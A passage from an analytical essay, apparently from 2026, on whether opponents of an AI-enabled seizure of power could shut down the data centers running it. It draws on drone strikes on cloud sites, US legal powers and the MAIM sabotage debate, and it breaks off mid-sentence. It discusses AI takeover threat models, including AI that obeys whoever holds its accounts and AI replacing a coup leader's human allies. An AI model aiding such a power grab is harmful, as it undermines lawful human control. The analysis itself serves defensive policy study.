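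Anyone rebuilding a data center would also have to find the materials and equipment. A 100 MW site needs about 2,700 tons of copper, 150 to 200 tons of transformer steel and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel, according to *Data Centers at Risk* by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. The institute compiled these estimates from several sources. It also says that only two American factories make transformers of the size such sites need, and that China produces over 70% of the world's transformer steel.

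The institute says in one place that transformer delivery times have risen from under a year to more than four years, and in another that they are more than two years. Even the shorter wait is longer than the fastest campuses took to build, so their builders must have ordered early or found another source of electricity. A power seeker whose site had just burned down would have to join the end of the queue. If he already controlled the government, though, he could take transformers meant for someone else.

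Paying to rebuild a data center would be easier for a head of state than for a company. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, replacing Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. Damage that left the servers intact would cost much less to repair, but it might still keep the site offline for months.

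But a power seeker may not need to rebuild. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. Moving to someone else's working data center takes much less time than building one, though it requires the owner's agreement or enough control over the owner to do without it.

### What would losing one campus leave?

Anthropic's computing power is fairly concentrated. At the end of May 2026, Epoch AI listed the company as the user of four campuses with the equivalent of about 1.35 million H100s, about half of them at New Carlisle. Without New Carlisle, the other three would still have had about 660,000, or 13 times the 50,000 that 100,000 AI workers might need. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, was more exposed at the end of 2025. It had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all of them at two sites in Memphis.

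Google's computing is spread much more widely. By late May 2026, its accelerators were running at 13 of the campuses in Epoch AI's records. Together they were equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, with no more than 310,000 at any one campus and more than 50,000 at each of twelve. A Google executive attempting a coup with 100,000 agents could in principle run them all from any one of those twelve, so opponents would have to shut down all twelve to be sure of stopping the agents.

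The number of campuses a company has can overstate its ability to withstand a strike, because neighbouring sites may share power lines or a regional grid. Three of Google's 13 sites are around Omaha. In New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centers near part of Meta's Prometheus. A regional blackout could affect several campuses and companies at once, including companies with no part in the coup.

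Losing the largest campus would do more damage to a power seeker who relied on a lead in AI research. That research can use all the computing he has, and the biggest training runs need many thousands of accelerators working closely together. But the biggest training run doesn't always take place at the biggest data center. Several customers may share one campus, and developers have linked separate campuses to train a single model, though on a smaller scale.

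## What happened when data centers were bombed or lost power?

In 2026, apparently for the first time, armed forces attacked the data centers of large cloud companies, in the Gulf and later in Russia and Ukraine. These attacks are the best evidence so far on whether a capable and determined attacker can shut down a data center and how long it stays down. Fires and grid faults add some evidence about recovery in peacetime.

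### The drone strikes of March 1

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, groups its data centers into regions. Each region has several availability zones, and each zone is one or more data centers with separate power, cooling and network connections. A customer can run a service in two or three zones at once so that it continues if one fails. AWS had three zones in the United Arab Emirates and three in Bahrain.

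In late February the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, something hit an AWS data center in the UAE and started a fire. AWS's first notice, quoted by 404 Media, mentioned only "objects". The fire department shut off both the outside power and the backup generators while it fought the fire.

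A day and a half later AWS attributed the damage to drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). Drones had directly hit two of its sites in the UAE, and another had landed close enough to damage a site in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

An internal AWS document suggests that a drone can disable a data center without destroying most of its servers. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026), a Czech article that draws on Business Insider's report of the document, describes one building with significant structural damage, water inside, failed cooling, 14 server racks out of service and five more affected. If the rack count is right, most of the machines there stopped because the building could no longer support them. At the second building, the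 document recorded only an indirect hit and a small fire, although AWS had publicly called both hits direct.

Two of the three UAE zones and one in Bahrain went offline. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists some of the organisations that reported disruption: three large banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank), two payments firms, the data company Snowflake, and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service.

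### Why the spare zones didn't help

AWS designs a region to survive the loss of one zone. That is a sensible design if zones break down for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of three zones breaks down on one day in 1,000. The chance that a particular pair breaks down on the same day is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

There are three possible pairs, so the region loses two zones on about three days in a million, or roughly once in 900 years.

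Multiplying the zones' chances of failure only works if the failures are independent, and an attacker makes them happen together. An attacker who strikes all three zones on one day, with an even chance of disabling each, has an even chance of disabling at least two. The zones of one region are typically within about 100 km of each other, so a country whose drones can reach one can probably reach the others.

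Losing a second zone is much worse than losing the first. If three zones share the work equally and one fails, the other two must each do 50% more work. If two fail, the last must do three times its usual work, which is possible only if AWS had left most of its machines idle. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that AWS eventually acknowledged the damage went beyond what its services could withstand.

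A power seeker with several campuses would have the same problem. Three sites would protect him well against a fire or a broken transformer, but less well against an opponent who can reach all three.

### What Amazon confirmed and what Iran claimed

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS handled work for the US military there. AWS declined to comment on that claim and confirmed only that a drone had landed nearby. Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, a Slovenian overview from November, still treated it as unclear whether Iran had aimed at the site.

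Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on March 24. On April 1 the Financial Times reported another fire at a site linked to AWS, citing a person familiar with the matter. AWS confirmed losing a second Bahrain zone in April, which took the whole region offline. By then an internal memo described zones in both countries as "hard down" and gave no date for their return, according to Tom's Hardware. Oracle, another American cloud company, also suffered damage to a site in Dubai.

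In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they regarded as possible targets, including large American technology firms and G42, the UAE's main AI company. They told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces. Days later Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a very large AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners.

The biggest claim came on July 21, after a truce had broken down, when the Revolutionary Guards announced that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data center in Bahrain. They described the attack as retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for this, and Amazon, Bahrain and the United States did not confirm it. The region had already been offline for months, so the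 outage there was not evidence for or against the claim. ABNA's *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* (2026), from an Iranian news agency, claims that satellite images confirmed the strike. It also claims that work on OpenAI's Abu Dhabi project had stopped completely, which is wrong. In October the company building it still expected to deliver the first 200 MW by the end of the year.

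On September 15 AWS announced that it could not recover any data stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that work was continuing on the other two UAE zones. AWS promised an update on the UAE "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027, at least ten months after the first strike.

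Some computers in the UAE never stopped. In the spring AWS said that some customers' systems were still working normally, though it strongly advised all customers to move their systems out of the region. ABNA, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that five of more than 130 services in the UAE had been restored. It concludes that over 96% of the computing was still down, but that doesn't follow, because one service may run on a handful of servers and another on thousands. Still, more than six months after a few drone strikes, Amazon, one of the world's richest companies, had not got either region working properly.

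The threats continued in late October, when the speaker of Iran's parliament warned Gulf governments and investors not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran (EnterpriseAM, *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026). Construction still went on at more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf, with some delays and much higher insurance costs.

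### Moving was quick and repair was slow

Careem moved its systems to another AWS region overnight and announced the next day that everything was working again. Most other customers eventually moved too. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that these customers restored backups or copied whatever data they could still reach. The customers who permanently lost data had kept their only copy in Bahrain or in the worst-hit UAE zone.

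Repair took far longer because the work had to be done in order and during a war. Builders had to make the structure safe and dry it out before anyone could replace the power and cooling equipment. Local authorities controlled access, and new attacks interrupted the work. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route into the Gulf, made heavy electrical equipment slower and more expensive to deliver.

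A power seeker would care both how quickly he could resume work elsewhere and how quickly the damaged data centers could be repaired. If he had copies of his model weights and records at another site and found enough accelerators, he might be working again within days, and the months of repair would hardly matter to him. But accelerators are harder to find than the common servers that an ordinary app like Careem mostly needs, which a big cloud company has in every region. Someone who needed 50,000 accelerators would have to find that many free at once. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions is an AWS partner, told Haranas that few people realise how scarce computing capacity is, especially for running AI models.

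### Strikes in Russia and Ukraine

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit data centers in six regions of European Russia. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) reported that the sites had links to the internet companies Yandex and VK, the bank Sberbank and the federal tax service. One target was a 63 MW campus in Kaluga, the largest in Russia. Several parts of it went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

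A campus the size of Kaluga's, filled with accelerators, could probably run 100,000 ordinary agents. Drones disrupted Kaluga but knocked out only parts of it, so a power seeker who needed just a fraction of such a campus might have kept operating in the rest.

Yandex recovered better than AWS. It restored more than 97% of its cloud customers' data and gave up on recovering the other 2.84%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Customers who had used its backup tools lost no data. Yandex also opened a new availability zone without disclosing its location.

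Few Russian companies had anywhere else to move their computing. Industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that customers already occupied nearly 90% of the country's cloud capacity, and Moscow reportedly had only about 50 MW of unused data center space. Some companies began moving work to Kazakhstan or looking for backup sites in Belarus. President Putin ordered private data centers to set aside 10% of their capacity for Russian information services. Owners can keep using that capacity until a government commission asks for it, and must then hand it over within 24 hours.

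A head of state who lost his own computers during a seizure of power could issue a similar order. It would help him little unless the private sites had accelerators, as they would in a country with a large AI industry. His opponents would then have to stop data centers belonging to companies that did not want to take part.

Russia has also attacked Ukrainian data centers, though most of what is known comes from its own defence ministry. The ministry announced strikes on several sites in Kyiv in September and early October, and on one in Dnipro on the night of December 2, and said Ukraine's armed forces used them for communications or processing intelligence. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), a Russian report, doesn't describe the damage in Dnipro, but mentions that several Ukrainian internet and hosting companies had trouble providing service after strikes on a telecoms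 center and a phone company's office in late September. These reports don't show that Ukraine's army lost a capability it needed.

### Outages without an attack

On July 10, 2024, a power line fault in Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and many data centers disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, estimated the lost demand at about 1,500 MW. That is more than the computers at Colossus 2, the largest AI campus, can draw. The data centers' own equipment, not a utility, had switched them to backup power to protect the computers, and staff at some sites had to reconnect them to the grid by hand.

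The grid operators had a sudden surplus of electricity because power stations were still producing for data centers that had switched to batteries and generators. If an opponent persuaded a power company to disconnect a campus, its computers might also stay on at first. How long they stayed on would depend on the site's generators and fuel. In the UAE, firefighters stopped the first site completely because they shut down its generators as well.

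South Korea's government suffered a much longer outage after a lithium battery caught fire at the state data center in Daejeon on September 26, 2025. Workers were moving batteries out of a server room at the time. The interior ministry said the fire directly damaged 96 government systems. The cooling had also failed, so the center shut down the rest to keep them from overheating, which took 647 systems offline in all. The ministry later raised that count to 709. The outage disrupted services including post office banking, the government's online portal and mobile identity cards. Civil servants permanently lost 858 terabytes of files from a shared online drive that had no backup elsewhere.

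Restoring all the systems took well over a month. South Korea was not under attack and its government had every reason to hurry, so this is probably a fair guide to how fast a capable state can recover from one badly damaged building. A ruler who had replaced his officials with AI and kept it all in one such center would have lost much of his administration for several weeks.

### Would an AI campus in a coup go down the same way?

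The cloud regions Iran hit mostly do the computing for banks, shops and apps. No frontier AI campus has been attacked yet. Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned 5 GW campus covering 26 square kilometres, was still under construction in October. An attack by a few drones, enough to disable a cloud building, would leave most of a campus that size standing. But damage to the cooling, or to a few of the machines in a large training run, could stop much more than the part that was hit. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centers are hard to protect from drones because "They're big, sprawling industrial structures. They're on Google Maps." The UAE is considering a network of smaller sites instead of the single campus.

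Iran was also already at war, with drones and missiles ready. American and Israeli aircraft were bombing it, so attacking an American company's buildings added little to its risk. Generals or ministers opposing a coup would have to decide whether to bomb their own country, possibly before they were sure a coup was under way.

The Gulf strikes also interrupted banking, payments and transport for people with no connection to the war. Commercial data centers serve many customers, so opponents who bombed one to stop a power seeker might cut off banking and communications for people whose support they needed. Bombing a campus used by only one AI company would cause less of this harm.

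Iran's strikes did damage in the Gulf but did not disable the opponent they were aimed at. AWS kept selling computing from its other regions, and the failures stayed local, unlike those from some earlier software faults at cloud companies. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that the US keeps classified government work in data centers on its own soil, although the strikes may have affected some contractors' data. In July American forces were bombing Iran every night. Strikes like these would matter more against an enemy who depended on the buildings hit, such as a company leader with most of his accelerators on one campus.

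## Who inside a country could shut its data centers down?

Iran attacked Amazon's data centers from abroad, but people resisting a seizure of power in their own country could often shut down a data center without weapons. Its owner can switch the machines off, the power company can disconnect it, and police can enter the building and shut it down. The options left depend mostly on who is seizing power. A president, for example, gives orders to many of the people who would have to act against him.

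The table covers the United States. The delays are rough estimates for someone who has already decided to act and meets no armed resistance.

| Who | Legal power | Practical power | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and staff | Can stop their own machines, though customers may sue | Complete while they control the site | Minutes to hours |
| Utility and grid operator | Can cut off large customers to protect the grid | Can stop grid power but not on-site generators | Minutes in a power shortage, otherwise until an official order arrives |
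| Courts and police | Warrants, arrests and injunctions | Can occupy a site that nobody defends by force | Hours with strong evidence, weeks if the owner contests it |
| State governor | Emergency powers, state police, National Guard | Strong unless the president intervenes | Days |
| President | Emergency, procurement and communications law | Very strong | Hours to days |
| Armed forces | Mostly limited to the president's orders | Can take or destroy almost any site | Hours after the order |

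### Owners and power companies

Often one company owns a data center and another uses it. Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus and Anthropic runs its models there, so either company could stop the work. The technicians in the building may not know that anything is wrong. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Erich Sanchack, who runs the data center services company Salute, compared his firm to a road builder with no control over the traffic.

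The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires power companies to be able to cut off large customers when the grid is so short of power that operators must black out part of it. The requirement covers customers that connect after December 31, 2025. According to Utility Dive, a trade publication, it applies to those that use at least 75 MW, and they must install shutoff equipment before they can connect.

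That equipment would work just as well in a coup, but the law covers only electricity shortages. A utility that suspected a customer of plotting against the government would probably want an official order before disconnecting it. A site big enough to run 100,000 ordinary agents could also fall below the threshold.

Texas law doesn't always require data centers to shut down their computers in a power emergency. ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, can have large customers either reduce their demand or switch to their own generators. A data center that switches to generators can comply while its computers keep running.

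The federal government also authorized the use of data centers' backup generators during a winter storm in January 2026. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, asked for emergency powers on January 24 and received them the same day, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The powers allowed ERCOT to order data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort, and expired three days later. The order exempted generators serving critical needs, including defence, according to Click2Houston (2026). Bisnow reported that demand stayed low enough that grid operators never asked data centers in Texas to start their generators. The government can evidently issue an emergency order within hours, but this one was meant to protect the grid without turning off any computers.

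### Courts, police and governors

A company leader who plotted to overthrow the government could be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law. Prosecutors with strong evidence can get a warrant within hours, and police can then secure the data center and arrest people. But courts have no force of their own. The US Marshals, who enforce federal court orders, belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

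Courts also take longer when the government itself has broken the law. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills, and their owners sued. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts that the Supreme Court found the seizure unlawful, but the ruling came eight weeks after the order. A power seeker who needed a data center for a few days could get what he wanted before a court ruled against him.

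Governors command the state police and, unless the president takes it over, the state's National Guard. Texas recently tested a governor's authority over new data centers. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to audit every data center seeking a grid connection, and to approve none until they had finished. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reported that the grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking more than 1,800 large projects, about 90% of them data centers, with requests totaling 474 GW, over five times the grid's record demand. The 335 data centers that Cobler's newspaper had counted as already operating in Texas could keep running.

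Gov. Abbott's order pausing data center approvals in Texas exempted projects with their own power and those outside ERCOT's territory, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that the order might delay about 300 large data centers.

Abbott's administration took weeks to carry out his directive. He extended the pause to environmental permits on September 21, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). In October two campaign groups noticed that the environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits. The agency then shut down its entire automated filing system and made applicants file on paper, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reported. By late November it was processing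 permits again. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had also promised a moratorium.

The pause did get companies to answer questions. Regulators had earlier asked 377 data center firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs. Once a grid connection was at stake, ERCOT heard from 93% of 465 projects. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies differ, but a state clearly has more influence over a company that still needs its approval. The audit also asked who had a controlling interest in each project, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Opponents of a coup would want to know this beforehand, for running sites as well as planned ones.

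### What a president could order

A US president can declare a national emergency, which may unlock special powers in other laws. The National Emergencies Act contains few limits, according to *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. But most of the powers that apply to data centers exist to keep something running, so they would help a president keep computers on more than shut them down.

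Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the basis of the January order in Texas, is an example. In May 2025, eight days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department used it to keep the plant open. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, calls the order unprecedented in several ways and describes continuing lawsuits over who should pay. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program thinks such orders are legally shaky. Section 202(c) covers the delivery of electricity as well as its generation, so a president might try to use it to stop a utility from disconnecting a data center he needed.

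Another relevant law is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Its main power lets the president require a company to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. That is narrower than nationalising industry, which some people came to see as a use of the act after talk of invoking it during the COVID pandemic, according to CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre. According to a separate Lawfare analysis, the government could make an enormous range of demands on an AI company, and each would need its own legal justification.

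In early 2026, defence officials warned Anthropic that they might use the Defense Production Act to gain wider use of its models without its approval. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* quotes experts who thought this would be unprecedented and open to legal challenge.

Legal challenges may come too late to matter. The Energy Department also used the act to restart an oil pipeline in California, which was pumping within days for the first time in over a decade, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026), an American think tank. California sued the pipeline company, Sable, for trespassing on state property, and Sable asked a federal court to confirm that the order freed it from state law. But Sable was happy to cooperate, whereas an AI company that objected could work slowly or refuse.

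Under the U.S. Code, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president shut or take over communications facilities, with compensation for the owners. For wired networks, this power requires a war or the threat of one. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania describes these powers as nebulous and largely forgotten. The researcher Matthew Conaty warns that another part of the section, which lets the president give some messages priority, could be used to justify overreach, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*. It is unclear whether a data center counts as a communications facility, though the fibre lines that connect it more plausibly do.

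Federal troops generally may not act as police inside the United States. The Insurrection Act makes an exception for rebellion, and the president decides when to use it.

### The contrast with China

China's government could shut down a data center faster than the American government could, because state-owned companies run the grid and officials needn't expect a long court case. In June 2021, authorities in Sichuan province gave power companies two days to cut off 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines, which, like data centers, are buildings full of running computers. Abbott's pause, by comparison, took weeks to reach every agency and never applied to sites already operating.

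This speed would help the Chinese leadership stop a company boss or a rebellious general, but it would not help anyone stop the leadership itself, because the provincial officials, grid companies, courts and army all answer to the Communist Party. The American system is slower and many people in it can object, and some of them could still act if the president were the one seizing power.

### How each power seeker would fare

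A company leader trying to seize power would be the most exposed to a shutdown, since the state can occupy his buildings and he has no lawful way to resist. If the company rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, officials might only have to persuade the chips' owner to cut it off. If it owns its data centers, police might have to enter several sites in different states at once. The FBI could do that, but the decision would be harder than the operation. Officials might have little evidence beyond a whistleblower's account, and they would be asking a judge to close one of the country's most valuable companies, perhaps one that supplies their own software.

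If the head of state is the one seizing power, federal agencies are unlikely to shut the data centers down, because they work for him. The best chance is probably that private owners or their employees turn the machines off before federal agents arrive. A governor could send state police, but might lose control of the National Guard. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the Guard to keep Black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent in the army. Eisenhower was enforcing a court order, but a president attempting a coup could use the same power to break the law.

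The five largest AI campuses are in five different states. The governors of those states would matter more to a shutdown than the other 45, and several of the five might be allies of the president.

A military commander has troops who can take a data center but no legal authority to do so on his own. He would also depend on civilians to run the models, because his soldiers may not know how. But the staff may not recognize him as a rebel at first, and they may cooperate if his soldiers arrive with what seems to be an order from the president.

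If an outside group rents computers, its provider can cut it off. A group that hacks into other people's machines is harder to shut down, because its work may be spread across computers that their owners need. If a group captures a building, the authorities can surround it and disconnect the power, and nobody in government has much reason to hesitate.

### Would they be willing to do it?

Someone with the ability and legal right to shut down a data center may still hesitate, because a data center usually serves many people. Dave Wulf, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Bloomberg Government that losing one could affect banks, pipelines, hospitals and defence manufacturers. The department's cybersecurity agency had planned to study how such a failure would spread, but the work stopped during a partial government shutdown in 2026. An official facing a coup might therefore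 have to order a shutdown without knowing what else it would disrupt.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Their main aim is to stop one company from controlling everything, but this could also make a shutdown easier, because officials could turn off one provider without disabling the government.

Data center staff may not know whom to obey if a governor tells them to stop while a federal department tells them to continue. Any of the three companies that use Colossus 2 could also ask a court to keep it open. In the California pipeline dispute, oil kept flowing during the legal arguments. Such delays favour whoever already controls the machines, which in a coup would usually be the power seeker.

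### Seizure is likelier than destruction

A government that can enter a data center has little reason to bomb it. The largest campuses would cost tens of billions of dollars to replace, and their servers may hold evidence of the plot. An occupation can also be undone if the suspicion of a plot turns out to be wrong. Destroying a data center makes sense mainly when the power seeker has defended it well or when the opponents are about to lose control of it.

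Whoever seizes a data center may gain control of its AI. Suppose a general occupies a company's campus to stop its chief executive from taking over the country. The general now has the accelerators and possibly the model weights, and he can claim that the emergency requires him to use them. He could then attempt a takeover himself, with an army behind him. A head of state could also invent a plot as an excuse to seize the sites.

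Whoever takes over a data center still needs passwords, the model weights in a usable form, and people who know the system before they can run its models. The company's staff could refuse to help or lock the models before they leave. This protection weakens as AI takes over the staff's work, because an AI that obeys whoever holds the right account would not refuse.

The soldiers and officials who help with the seizure have their own reason to keep the data centers shut down. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup leader could eventually replace all of his human supporters with AI, including his closest allies. An officer who understood this might insist that the data centers stay shut down under joint guard until a court and the legislature both agreed to restart them. The officer would have to do this while the leader still needed him.

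## Would a foreign state sabotage or bomb the data centers?

If a president is seizing power, most of the people who could shut down his data centers by force work for him. A foreign government is outside his command and may already have the satellites, hackers and missiles to do it. The most developed argument that a government would use them is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It concerns competition between countries, mainly the United States and China, so it may not apply to a coup.

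### The case for sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state with sole control of AI that surpasses people in nearly every field could develop weapons that nobody else could resist. If the state lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too. The three therefore expect rivals to sabotage the project instead of waiting.

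In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. They argue that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. American and Chinese AI may be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja also think data centers are easy to attack, because their size and heat make them hard to put underground.

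A rival would start with spying, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and their power supply, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down. If both sides expect this escalation, neither should start the race.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend ways to keep sabotage possible but limited. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, allow inspections, and avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. They also want governments to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians.

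### Would a rival know when to attack?

MAIM takes its name from Mutual Assured Destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy, explain why this deterrence has worked. Each side would see the missiles coming, know who had launched them and still be able to retaliate with near-certain success. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand the arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney think AI sabotage lacks several of these features and may lack the rest.

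Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state disrupts the project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, and this can work even if nobody learns who did it. That is a good answer to the objections about retaliating and identifying the attacker, but a rival still has to recognise when to act. AI improves in small steps, and a country can keep advancing without ever taking a step that obviously justifies an attack.

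In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why rivals may misjudge each other's progress:

- Chips and data centers are easy to count, but better methods can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had taken much less infrastructure than its American competitors.
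- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on advanced AI at once.
- Spying on a rival's AI can itself provoke the rival, who may suspect that the spies want to steal the technology.

Arnold imagines that the United States notices China stockpiling chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. The United States could also miss a new Chinese method and do nothing until it is too late.

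Inspections would help, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, thinks the plan for getting them is circular. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a state needs inspectors to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer limits that apply much earlier and are easier to check, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in data centers. These limits would also restrict what a power seeker could do with AI, even if no one suspected him.

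Hendrycks and Khoja think a fully automated research programme is a clear enough trigger, and that it would need months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no country seems eager to test the threshold.

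That example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy, from a 2018 US nuclear strategy document, as a reason for China not to attack American AI projects. If a vague nuclear threat stops foreign hackers from attacking the power grid, it may also stop them from attacking a data center.

### Would an attack stop the project?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to MAIM within days of its publication. All three were at RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of work for the US armed forces. Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The five largest campuses hold only about an eighth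 of the world's AI computing, so destroying them all would leave most of it running. But an attacker wouldn't need to hit everything if it knew which few sites were training the most dangerous model.

MIRI expects sabotage to slow AI projects without stopping them. Developers who discover that a training run was sabotaged can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI, but both kept making progress.

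Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. The threat forces a racing state to spend money on protection, and it may steer developers away from the riskiest methods. A state that ignores warnings and fortifies its laboratories also reveals its intentions. But MIRI argues that a delay is a weak deterrent if the prize is world domination. Higher stakes give a rival more reason to attack, but they also give the leading state more reason to continue.

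### Would the threat make war more likely?

Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might go to war over a misunderstanding. They called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses what kept the peace in the Cold War. Neither superpower could gain by striking first then, because the other's weapons would survive, but MAIM keeps each side permanently ready to strike first.

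He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each hide, disperse and defend its computers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue for making the AI industry more resilient.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states that fear for their survival will consider attacking whether or not rules exist, and that agreed warnings and inspections should make a mistaken attack less likely. They think a country with little advanced AI, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it had lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

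The two sides disagree mostly about how suddenly very powerful AI will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no government faces a single desperate moment. If recursive self-improvement gave one country a huge lead within a few months, the promises of restraint he describes would be much harder to keep.

Attitudes to bombing data centers may have changed since this debate began. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that governments saw AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Since then, Iran has struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf, and Ukraine has struck data centers in Russia despite Russia's nuclear weapons. Both attackers were already at war, so neither case shows that a state would start a war to destroy a data center.

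### One author's estimate

Delaney (2025) reviewed the debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). He divided the argument into three premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the United States leads in AI and China is considering sabotage.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. China has good spies and would probably notice that American AI was improving quickly. But even superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

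**China then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months: 60%.** Governments take great risks to stay in power, and China would have little reason to trust American promises of restraint. But it would fear retaliation and might hope to keep up by stealing American models. Delaney notes that the United States apparently couldn't tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so even a limited strike could start a nuclear war.

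There is an estimated 60% chance that the United States then backs down. The American public would probably care more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China. But hawks might win the argument, and officials might think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" and then done little.

Multiplying the three gives

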